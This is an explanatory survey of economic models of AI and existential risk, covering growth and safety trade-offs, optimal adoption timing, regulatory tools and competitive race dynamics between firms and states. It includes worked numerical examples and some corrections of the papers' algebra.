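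In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier example, where safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, accelerating technology from (1 + t)^0.5 to (1 + t)^1.5 reduces the probability of surviving forever from 14% to zero.

Step risk can also reverse the result. Suppose that technology advances by v steps a year, that state risk adds a constant s to the annual hazard rate, and that step risk adds k × v^ζ. Crossing a stretch of L steps takes L/v years, so

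cumulative hazard = L × (s/v + k × v^(ζ−1)).

The exponent ζ measures how the danger of new experiments depends on how many take place at once. With ζ = 1, as in Jones's models, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so going faster reduces state risk without changing total step risk. With ζ above 1, the hazard is convex in speed, so ten experiments in one year are more dangerous than ten spread over several years. Going faster then still reduces state risk but increases total step risk.

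With ζ = 2, the safest speed is √(s/k). The table uses made-up values of L = 10, s = 1% and k = 0.25%.

| Steps per year | Years needed | Hazard from state risk | Hazard from step risk | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

The December 2025 version gives the general form of this result in a passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM. If the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, the growth rate that minimizes risk can be finite, but it is above zero whenever there is any state risk. In their abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that this rate "may easily be high". Below it, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so society faces no trade-off.

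The safest speed is above zero, but it can still be very low. If the state risk in the example is 0.01% a year instead of 1%, the safest speed falls from 2 steps a year to 0.2, and the crossing takes 50 years instead of 5. Whether today's AI development is above or below the safest speed depends on s, k and ζ, which nobody has measured. 2PM nevertheless concludes that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk, which is true only below the safest speed.

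### How wealth makes risk rise and then fall

The acceleration argument assumes that the world will eventually become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a planner will spend a growing share of income on safety. They call the result an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory in environmental economics that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

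In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology A determine how much society could consume. The planner chooses the fraction x that it does consume and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant and β is greater than α. Technology by itself makes the world more dangerous, but a society that held its consumption constant and put all further growth into safety could bring the hazard down.

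While people are poor, the planner sets x = 1 and accepts every new danger. At some level of wealth, sacrifices become worthwhile. From then on, the planner keeps the benefit of slightly higher consumption equal to the harm from the extra risk, which means that

C^(1−γ) = β × hazard rate × value of the future,

where C is consumption. With γ above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling, for the same reason as in Jones's model, so the hazard rate has to fall as C rises. At γ = 1.5, each doubling of consumption eventually lowers the hazard rate that the planner will tolerate by about 29%. With γ at 1 or below, the value of the future keeps growing and the hazard rate falls too slowly or not at all. The probability of surviving forever is then zero.

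The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats year 75 as the present. The hazard rate is then about 0.1% a year and rising, in relative terms, by 2% a year. It peaks around year 100, at about 0.18% by the paper's formula, and in the long run falls by only 0.4% a year in relative terms, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The probability of surviving forever from the present onward is about 65%. Less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative hazard comes before the peak, and the rest comes during the long decline, when policy is already strict and getting stricter.

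Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate a sudden jump in technology worth ten years of growth. The jump removes ten years from the hazard curve and raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the decade after the jump, however, the probability of catastrophe is about 1.3%, compared with 1.1% without it. By a rough calculation from their parameters, cumulative risk stays above its no-jump level for about a century.

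Policy also changes the effect of step risk. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the simulation. Without a policy response, the limit is 1. The higher limit relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at the same cost as one, such as testing wastewater for new viruses, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory must buy separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates this advantage.

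### Long-run results and the coming decades

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper began as a 2019 draft by Aschenbrenner alone, and the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford issued a working-paper version in 2020. The 2019 draft contains both long-run results and a simulated transition path, which are useful for different purposes.

In the draft, the planner divides workers and scientists between consumption and safety. The hazard rate is proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is now the total output of consumer goods and H the total output of safety goods. The long-run results depend on how the two exponents compare:

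- If ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even when the share of resources going to safety never changes.
- If ε is moderately larger than β, a fixed share leads to disaster. A planner with γ above 1 can still prevent it by moving nearly everyone into safety work over time, and the hazard rate then falls exponentially toward zero.
- If ε is much larger than β, catastrophe is certain whatever society does.

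Aschenbrenner considers it unlikely that ε is smaller than β, because risk seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has probably not fallen. The boundary between the other two cases depends on how well research turns a growing population into better technology. At the pessimistic end of the estimates, an ε of 0.75 and a β just below 0.5 would make catastrophe certain. The draft therefore does not settle which case applies to the real world.

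These results show whether safety is attainable and through what kind of change, but they don't include dates. In the middle case, almost no workers end up making consumer goods, compared with about 95% at the point in the simulation that represents today.

The simulated path covers roughly 1,600 years, with the present at year 600. Aschenbrenner notes that someone who looked only at the few centuries around the present would probably see nothing but rising risk. The probability of survival from today is 19.3%. If the population grows by 2% a year instead of 1% for 30 years, which speeds up the whole economy, the probability rises to 20.8%. But at first the hazard rate climbs faster, and an observer hundreds of years later would still conclude that the extra growth had been a mistake.

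Higher output must also last if it is to raise the probability of survival. In another run, population grows by 2% a year for 40 years and then not at all for 40, which returns it to its old trend. This lowers the probability of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because the boom adds to the hazard while it lasts but does not make later generations richer or more careful.

For the next few decades, then, the simulated path indicates that the hazard will rise, and will rise faster if growth speeds up. It can't indicate when the hazard will peak. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft and the two-author 2024 version both set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, yet the peak is at least a century or two away in the draft and about 25 years away in the later version. The two authors chose the later version's parameters partly to make the graph clear.

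### Objections to the curve

*Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's article for general readers in Works in Progress, shows risk as a curve that rises and then falls, with a dot on the rising side to mark where humanity might be now. In a forum discussion of the article, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter asked whether speeding through the risky period would still make sense if the dot were further to the left, and suggested that the argument might fail if the peak were high enough.

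If speed only shortens the time spent at each stage, without making any stage more dangerous, it reduces cumulative hazard, and a higher peak in the hazard rate makes the reduction larger. The argument weakens if hurrying also makes each stage more dangerous. In the three-level example, the fast society has half the cumulative hazard of the slow one. If haste raised its hazard rate at the second level from 2% to 5% a year, the two societies would have equal cumulative hazard, and any further increase would make the fast society worse off.

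If today's hazard rate were very low, the choice between waiting and advancing would depend on how much people value the distant future. At a rate of 0.001% a year, humanity could wait 1,000 years at a total risk of about 1%, while crossing the second level would carry a risk of 18% even at the faster speed. Waiting forever would still end in catastrophe, but people who care mainly about the next thousand years could reasonably prefer to wait.

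Another forum discussion, *Existential risk and economic growth*, includes more specific reasons why haste could raise the curve for AI. One participant cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and currently gets less effort, so slower growth would allow more time for safe AGI to catch up. The same participant cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people. The discussion also includes Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be deadly. Drawing faster brings the deadly ball sooner without changing the chance of drawing it, which corresponds to step risk with ζ = 1.

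The later versions address part of this. The 2024 version includes step risk and the exponent ζ, and the 2025 version acknowledges that too much speed can increase total risk. Neither change fully addresses Dai's and Yudkowsky's arguments about safety research falling behind capability. In the 2024 model, the planner can get as much safety as it likes at any moment by giving up consumption. The model has no state variable for safety knowledge that takes years to accumulate.

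A different objection concerns the hazard equation. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the curve the best argument that today's danger is temporary. But he objects that the early model ties risk to consumption, when new technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the hazard depend directly on technology, and they believe the new model withstands his criticism.

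It answers the complaint about consumption, but the constant exponents are still an assumption, and some future technology may raise the hazard in a way that money can't offset. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe their model of step risk as "in no sense a thorough study".

They also warn against reading the paper as a case for leaving AI unregulated. Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner. If policy is far from optimal, the benefit of acceleration may shrink or disappear. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the actual response to existential risk falls well short of optimal.

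### What a single planner leaves out

Shulman had made a related criticism of the first draft, which is quoted in a copy of the 2019 forum discussion. He argued that if countries could solve their conflicts and understood the risks well, they could combine very low existential risk with high consumption. If they can't, getting richer may not help, because fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology at any level of income.

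An adaptation of Jones's simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose two equal countries each have an AI. Running an AI raises consumption by 10% a year only in its own country, but adds 1% a year to a hazard that threatens both. A planner for the two countries weighs each AI's growth for half the people against its danger to everyone. The effective ratio g/δ is therefore 5, which is below the current value of life of 6, so the planner leaves both AIs off.

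Acting alone, each government counts only its own citizens, so it faces a ratio of 10 and runs its AI until the value of life at home reaches 10, whatever the other country does. With γ = 1, that takes 40 years in each country, and the probability of catastrophe is 55% instead of zero. Expected welfare in both countries falls from 6 to about 4.5. With γ = 2, which means greater risk aversion, they stop after 4.5 years and the probability is about 9%, so rivalry still does damage, but less.

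*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, draft) combines growth with a race more fully. If racing makes the participants richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop, so risk can still rise and then fall, roughly as it does without competition. The outcome is often worse than a planner would choose, but it can match the planner's choice when one team has a large enough lead to take full precautions and still win.

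Rivalry also complicates the acceleration argument. When a single planner speeds up, safety policy adjusts immediately and fully. In a race, the pressure that speeds developers up may also lead them to cut safety work. The risk curve then becomes both narrower and taller, and whether the area under it shrinks depends on how closely safety keeps up with capability.

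## Models of when to deploy a risky technology

The planner in Jones's model knows the hazard rate before turning the AI on. In economists' models of deployment timing, people instead learn gradually whether a technology is harmful, so the solution is a deployment date or an adoption path.

### Adoption while the danger is unknown

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024, first released as a working paper in 2023) models an economy in which many sectors use an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster arrives at a random date, and from then on the technology damages every sector that uses it. Some of those sectors can't switch back to the old technology. The damage grows with the new technology's capability and varies by sector.

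Let µ be the probability that the flaw exists, given what society knows so far. A flawed technology causes the disaster at a rate of λ a year, so each quiet year is evidence of safety:

rate of change of µ = −λµ(1 − µ).

In the main example, λ is 5% and µ starts at 20%. Without a disaster, µ falls to 8.4% after 20 years and to 3.3% after 40.

A planner should switch a sector to the new technology once the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

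Q_N − Q_O > µλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, and η is the probability that a sector can't switch back. On the right, µλ is the chance of a disaster per year. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old output the sector could have returned to plus the continuing net harm, both discounted over all future years.

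Optimal adoption is gradual because sectors meet this condition at different times. A small advantage in output is enough where δ is low, but the planner waits for µ to fall further where δ is high. If every sector switched on the first day, a disaster in the example (η = 0.5) would trap half of them, including those with the most to lose.

The path is usually convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and speeds up, even though learning slows down as µ approaches zero. This is because the expected damage in a sector is proportional to µ × δ, so the largest δ the planner will accept rises roughly in line with 1/µ. When µ falls from 20% to 10%, 1/µ rises from 5 to 10. When µ falls from 4% to 2%, which takes slightly less time, 1/µ rises from 25 to 50, so many more sectors become safe enough to switch.

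A large growth advantage can instead make the path concave for a while, though it always turns convex later. The working paper states this condition backwards, but the proof in the *Online Appendix* by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) is correct. Learning also tends to produce a concave path if sectors differ in how much the technology helps them, rather than in how much it could hurt them.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

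The table uses Acemoglu and Lensman's formula and parameters. The old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and δ ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors. The last two columns show the share of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened yet.

| Year | Probability of a flaw (µ) | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
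| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology gets its first users about nine years earlier, because it becomes clearly better sooner. But it doesn't reach every sector until year 59, compared with year 43 for the slower one.

The reason is the term ρ − g_N, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. A sector stuck with a harmful technology suffers a loss that grows as the technology improves. At a growth rate of 2.6%, the present value of that loss is 71 times its first-year amount. At 3.8%, it is 500 times. Switching a year earlier gains only one year of extra output. Faster growth therefore greatly increases the loss from a permanent mistake, but does not greatly increase the loss from a short delay. As g_N approaches the discount rate, optimal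 adoption falls to zero.

A growth rate of 3.8% is close to the discount rate of 4%, so the example shows this effect at nearly its strongest. The result also requires damages that are large and grow with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman show in the appendix that if the damage in each sector is a fixed amount, faster growth speeds up optimal adoption.

The length of the wait is a less robust result than the shape of the path, because it also depends on how productive the two technologies are at first. In the example, they start out equally productive, so there is hardly any reason to switch in the early years, whatever the danger. If the slower-growing technology were twice as productive as the old one from the start, then under the same formula 26% of sectors would switch on the first day and all of them by about year 23.

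### Taxes and sector limits

Unregulated companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a company's own damage is the square root of the damage to society, so companies in a sector with δ = 4 count only 2. With the slower technology, they switch in about year 29, while the planner would wait until about year 40.

A tax on using the technology can close this gap. The right tax for each sector is the expected damage that its companies ignore:

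tax = µλη × (social damage − private damage) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

For the sector with δ = 4, the tax is about 20% of output in year 29 and 12% in year 40, when the company switches. The tax rises as the technology becomes more capable and shrinks as time passes without a disaster, so it eventually falls to zero only if λ is greater than g_N.

A regulator is unlikely to know the damage in every sector. A uniform tax can still produce the optimal path, but only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society are also those whose companies would suffer most. Acemoglu and Lensman give social media as a case where this condition may fail, since disinformation can be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. If ranking sectors by damage to society gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by damage to their own companies, the most dangerous sectors adopt the technology first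 under a uniform tax. The best uniform tax then keeps all sectors from adopting until a single date and lets them all adopt afterwards. In the example with the slower technology, that date is about year 35, which is about 17 years too late for the safest sectors and eight years too early for the most dangerous.

The alternative is a regulatory sandbox, which here means that sectors with low potential damage may adopt the technology freely while the others must wait until a set date. If companies in every sector ignore part of the damage, some sandbox of this kind always improves on no regulation. The regulator must sort sectors into two groups, which seems much more feasible than calculating a separate tax for each.

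### When use produces the information

In this model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. That makes waiting attractive, since µ still falls from 20% to 8.4% in 20 years under a complete ban. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm shows up only when people use the technology.

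The model has two periods. Full use of the technology brings a benefit b per period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner chooses what share of full use to allow in the first period, from 0 to 1. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share, so a planner who bans it in the first period learns nothing before the second.

Take b = 1, d = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9 for the second period. Without learning, the planner would adopt the technology only if the probability of harm was below b/d, or 25%. If adoption is reversible, trying the technology everywhere reveals the truth, and the planner can withdraw it after bad news. The trial is worthwhile if

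b − µd + 0.9 × (1 − µ)b > 0,

which holds up to a probability of harm of about 39%. (The manuscript prints a higher threshold, with a minus sign where its own payoff formula gives a plus.) The chance to learn therefore justifies using a technology that the planner expects to do harm on average in the first period.

If adoption is irreversible, the best level of first-period use for beliefs near 25% is

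1/2 + (b − µd) / (2 × 0.9 × µ(d − b)).

Learning leads the planner to adopt the technology in about 69% of the economy, instead of all of it, when the probability of harm is 20%. When the probability is 27%, learning leads the planner to adopt it in about 45% of the economy instead of not at all.

The right assumption for AI depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can reveal whether a model helps people write malware. Gans argues that these tests are worse at finding effects that depend on how people respond, such as how a new social media algorithm changes behaviour over time. Gans mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. The case for learning through use is much weaker for an absorbing catastrophe, because nobody can act on the lesson afterwards.

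Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, gives the regulator the same information as everyone else. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer that learns privately and a regulator that doesn't know what the developer might learn or how fast. The policy with the best worst-case result resembles a different kind of sandbox, with a fixed entry fee and no further tax on research until a hard limit, at which development must stop. Below the limit, the developer has full incentive to react to bad news. The limit protects against a developer that sees no disaster and stays just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, on the same evidence, would have stopped. The regulator should change the limit only when it learns something itself.

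### Going first, or letting a rival go first

Choi and colleagues model deployment by two competing companies over two periods. Each company's system is unsafe with probability p. A company that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and pays L in liability if its system is unsafe. A company that deploys in the first period learns whether its system is safe and withdraws it if not. If it waits, it can test the system privately, but the test may miss a flaw. If a company deploys alone and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when its rival enters.

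Choi and colleagues mostly study cases in which deploying an untested system loses money on average. The expected loss for a company with the market to itself is pL − (1 − p). If tests are perfect, the only reason to deploy early is the head start, which is worth

weight of the second period × probability that both systems are safe × (k − 1/2).

If the head start is worth more than the expected loss, each company deploys early whatever the other does. If it is worth less than half that loss, both wait. In between, each company deploys early only if it expects the other to, because two companies that deploy together split the market and therefore the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute early deployment in this middle range to the fear of missing out.

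If p is 55%, L is 1, k is 80% and both periods count equally, the expected loss is 0.10. If the two systems fail independently, both are safe with a probability of about 20%, so the head start is worth 0.06 and the companies may either deploy or wait. If the systems are always safe or unsafe together, as might happen if they are built on the same underlying model, both are safe with a probability of 45%. The head start is worth 0.135, and both companies deploy. Correlated failures encourage early release because a head start matters only against a rival that stays in the market, and a rival with an unsafe system leaves anyway.

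When tests are imperfect, correlation also gives companies a reason to wait, because a company can learn about its own system from the other's experience. The table shows a case of each kind, with perfectly correlated failures, L = 1 and equally weighted periods.

| | Premature release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the systems are unsafe | 55% | 59% |
| Chance that a test catches an unsafe system | 100% | 80% |
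| First mover's later market share | 80% | 60% |
| Profit if the rival waits: deploy / wait | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| Profit if the rival deploys: deploy / wait | 0.18 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.16 |

In the first case, both companies deploy and earn 0.18 each, although they would earn 0.23 each if both waited. In the second, both wait and earn 0.10 each. Their combined earnings would rise from 0.20 to 0.23 if one deployed first, but each would rather watch the other do it.

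If the correlation is less than perfect, a rival's failure changes a company's plans only if it outweighs the company's own clean test. Suppose that p is 55% and tests catch 80% of unsafe systems. After a clean test and a rival's failure, a company puts the probability that its own system is unsafe at 41% if the correlation is 0.5, and at 67% if it is 0.8. With L = 1, it deploys in the first case and stays out in the second, so waiting for the rival's result is useful only in the second case.

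Choi and colleagues call the delay "insufficient entry", but they measure it against the companies' joint profit. If a disaster would do great harm to the public and the two periods matter about equally, society is better off when neither company deploys an untested system. The public may therefore welcome a delay that costs the companies money. Premature release is harder to defend, and raising liability until a single company would choose the right date doesn't necessarily prevent it, because two companies would still compete for a head start.

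### What firms do before a rule takes effect

Companies can also respond to a rule between its announcement and the date it takes effect. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, anticipating a rule doesn't change adoption. A company can switch technologies at no cost until a disaster strikes, so a tax due next year gives it no reason to act differently today. When a sandbox ends, however, all the restricted sectors whose companies already want the technology switch on the same day.

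Anticipation matters more when a company can release a system only once. The model in Qi (2026), *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, can illustrate this. In the numerical example, a system's quality after t years of work is 1 − e^(−t), revenue is proportional to quality, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A company without rivals releases its system after 2.4 years, when quality is 91%.

Suppose a new law requires a quality of 98%, which takes four years to reach, but exempts anything released before the law takes effect in year 2. Waiting until year 4 is worth 0.66 to the company, and releasing just before year 2 is worth 0.71. The company therefore releases early, with a quality of 86%, so the law makes the system worse than if the company had released it after 2.4 years as planned. With only one year's notice, an early release would be worth just 0.57, so the company would wait and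 meet the standard. With three years' notice, it would keep to its planned release at 2.4 years. If the standard were already in force, the company could not avoid it by releasing early.

### A mandatory delay after completion

Yijiashun Qi, of the University of Michigan, posted the paper as a preprint in March 2026. It has not been peer reviewed, and Qi labels it "preliminary and incomplete". Qi claims that a waiting period before release makes AI systems worse.

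The main model has two companies, and the first to release gets 70% of the market. Neither risks waiting 2.4 years, because the other could release first. They release after only 0.38 years, when quality is 32% and going first is worth exactly as much as following later. Releasing after 2.64 years, when quality is 93%, would be best for society.

A regulator now requires companies to wait a period Δ between announcing that a system is finished and releasing it. During this time, they may not change the system, much as a drug company can't reformulate a drug while the regulator reviews it. Qi argues that companies still aim to release at 0.38 years, so they announce earlier. If Δ is 0.19 years, they freeze their systems after 0.19 years of work, with a quality of 17%, and the public gets a much worse product on the same date.

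This doesn't follow from the preprint's own payoff formula. A company that announces at date a earns

e^(−0.1(a + Δ)) × quality at date a × market share.

The delay multiplies this value by e^(−0.1Δ), whether the company leads or follows. Since both options lose the same proportion of their value, they are still equally attractive at 0.38 years. Companies therefore still announce after 0.38 years but release after 0.57, with the same 32% quality as before. In the appendix, Qi correctly cancels the common factor but then mistakenly subtracts the delay from the answer.

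If companies may keep improving their systems during the delay, their profits depend only on the release date. They announce earlier, after 0.19 years, but keep working until they release after 0.38 years, so neither the release date nor the quality changes. A delay longer than 0.38 years acts as a minimum development time. With a two-year delay, both companies announce immediately and release in year 2 with a quality of 86%. Qi expects any delay to improve quality in this case, but that would require a regulator who could tell whether an announced system was finished.

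Earlier announcements therefore don't coincide with worse systems in this model. They could if something outside the race fixed the release date. For example, a company contracted to deliver on 1 December would have to freeze its system earlier if the regulator imposed a waiting period.

Qi's argument for minimum quality standards is more convincing. With a standard of 93%, both companies release as soon as they meet it, after 2.64 years, because waiting longer would only cost them money. A tax equal to the harm that a system causes delays release only from 0.38 to 0.78 years, because companies still gain from being first. But a standard requires the regulator to measure quality, while enforcing a delay only requires checking the date. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to write technical standards for its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay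 in practice.

### Different paths to the same end point

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption doesn't affect whether or when the disaster happens. It determines how many sectors are exposed when it does. If X(t) is the share of sectors using the technology at time t, the share that can expect to get stuck with a harmful technology is

∫ 0.2 × λe^(−λt) × η × X(t) dt.

The 0.2 is the initial probability of a flaw. The table applies this to five policies for the slower-growing technology. "Companies decide" again assumes that private damage is the square root of social damage.

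| Policy | Use in year 60 if no disaster occurs | Expected share of sectors stuck |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors switch at once | 100% | 10.0% |
| Half switch at once, half after 20 years | 100% | 6.8% |
| All switch after 20 years | 100% | 3.7% |
| Companies decide | 100% | 2.8% |
| Optimal path | 100% | 2.0% |

If the technology is safe, every policy leads to full adoption, and the economies are the same in year 60. A comparison in that year would miss that the first policy exposes five times as many sectors as the last, and that the sectors exposed on the optimal path are mostly those with less to lose. It would also miss the output that sectors give up while they wait under more cautious policies.

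In Gans's reversible case, a country that tries a harmful technology everywhere and a country that bans it both end up without it. With b = 1 and d = 4, the first country loses 3 before it abandons the technology.

Competition can produce the same pattern. In the model of Choi and colleagues, when tests are perfect, every safe system and no unsafe one is on the market in the second period, whether the companies deployed early or waited. Only the harm in the first period differs. At p = 55%, the expected harm is 55% of that of a full disaster if both companies deploy early, and zero if both wait.

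## A race against an advancing safety threshold

In the deployment models, companies decide when to release a system they have already built. During a race, they also decide repeatedly how fast to build the next one, and each can react to the other's latest choice. Economists usually study such reactions with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice in every period. For instance, the two laboratories competing for a prize of 100 might both stay careful for years if each threatened to work fast forever once it saw the other work fast.

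Stafford and Trager point out that ordinary repeated games do not let stocks of arms or knowledge carry over from one period to the next. In these games, a laboratory that cheats this year starts next year level with its rival. In a real race it would start ahead, and the rival's threat to race would deter it less.

### A bargain that depends on the gap

In Stafford and Trager's own model, two states have different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery and may cause a failure that harms both states. The race ends when one state reaches "transformative AI", which takes an unknown number of discoveries. The leader can also give the follower some of its older discoveries.

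This makes a bargain possible. The follower stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, the leader hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. Paying the follower in cash would not work as well. The leader would keep pulling ahead until the follower could no longer threaten to catch up, and would then stop paying, so the follower, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race.

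In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a single discovery decides the outcome. If the leader is two discoveries ahead, both states accept the bargain. If it is only one ahead, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win. This "Goldilocks effect" arises when the stakes are high and everyday AI advances are valuable enough to keep even a distant follower in the race. When those advances are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up, so a large gap prevents the race.

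The bargain changes how much harm the states suffer before transformative AI arrives. In the example, a leader that does research alone takes 25 periods on average to get there. In each period, failures do 0.25 of harm to each state for every state doing research, so each suffers about 6.25 in total. If both race, the harm per period doubles, although the race may end a little sooner. Stafford and Trager also find that such bargains can hold when neither side can observe the other perfectly.

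Failures in this model are equally likely at every level of knowledge, and the game continues after them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* changes both assumptions.

### Two firms and a moving threshold

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had urged the US government, in a statement dated July, to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace the frontier without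 intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and preparation, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. The hazard rate is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the hazard rate is positive and either stays constant or rises with D, that firm's distance above the threshold. This is a state risk, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

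A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm earns

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose that both firms are exactly on the threshold. If both pace, which means advancing at speed g, they face no danger and their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). For each unit of current profit,

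value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard rises as they leave safety behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this rising hazard in one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard rate at which racing would be worth exactly as much as it is with the rising one:

value of racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard).

Racing is worth more than pacing if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing. Pacing then can't last, because a firm that stops pacing earns at least the value of racing, whatever its rival does.

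A second cutoff applies when the leader's rival will race regardless. The leader can still remove the danger for a while by pacing, because the danger depends only on the most capable firm's position. But the rival keeps advancing and eroding the leader's profits, so the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α rather than (1 − g)(α − β). Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

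With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current levels of the two capabilities and the safety threshold.

Greater danger therefore favours restraint. At an effective hazard of 0.4, the firms can't keep pacing, and racing forever makes disaster certain. At 1.1, they can pace forever in complete safety. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

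### When both outcomes are possible

In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm, and racing is worth 0.3448. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone.

To see why, suppose the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader's profit stays constant, because the gain from its own progress cancels the loss from its rival's, and its discounted profit over this period is about 0.150. Both then race, which adds 0.189 and brings the total to 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately. If the rival were going to pace after catching up, the leader would choose to pace until then, because its total discounted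 profit would be about 0.370.

The outcome therefore depends on what the leader expects its rival to do after catching up. A public call for pacing changes neither the profits nor the danger, but it might help here if it persuades each firm that the other will reciprocate. The model doesn't show how firms that expect a race come to expect restraint. Below the first cutoff, such a call would be useless, because each firm would break away even from a rival it trusted completely.

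### The same equilibrium from different starting points

Even in the pacing equilibrium, the firms don't always end up pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show this with a phase diagram, a map in which every point is a possible situation and arrows show where it leads. The horizontal axis is the distance D above safety, and the vertical axis is the gap between leader and follower. The follower always races until it has caught up, so the leader's choice determines the direction:

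- Below the threshold, both firms race and the point moves right. There is no danger yet.
- On the threshold, a leader that paces stays at zero distance while the follower closes the gap. The point moves straight down.
- A little above the threshold, the leader pauses. Safety and the follower both catch up, so the point moves left and down.
- Far above the threshold, the leader races forever. The point keeps moving right and the danger keeps growing.

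Some leaders a little above the threshold do best by racing slightly further before they pause, so the danger rises before it falls.

The example with an effective hazard of 0.9 makes it possible to calculate how much risk the firms bear along each route. Its hazard rate is about 6.4 × D. If two tied firms start at a distance D and pause, safety catches up after D/g units of time. The distance shrinks steadily during the wait, so

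cumulative hazard during the pause = 6.4 × D² / (2g).

By the paper's formulas, tied firms in this example pause if they start less than about 0.65 above safety and race forever if they start further above it.

| Starting distance above safety | What tied firms do | Time until safe | Chance of disaster before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pace | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | Pause, then pace | 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.2 | Pause, then pace | 0.4 | 23% |
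| 0.3 | Pause, then pace | 0.6 | 44% |
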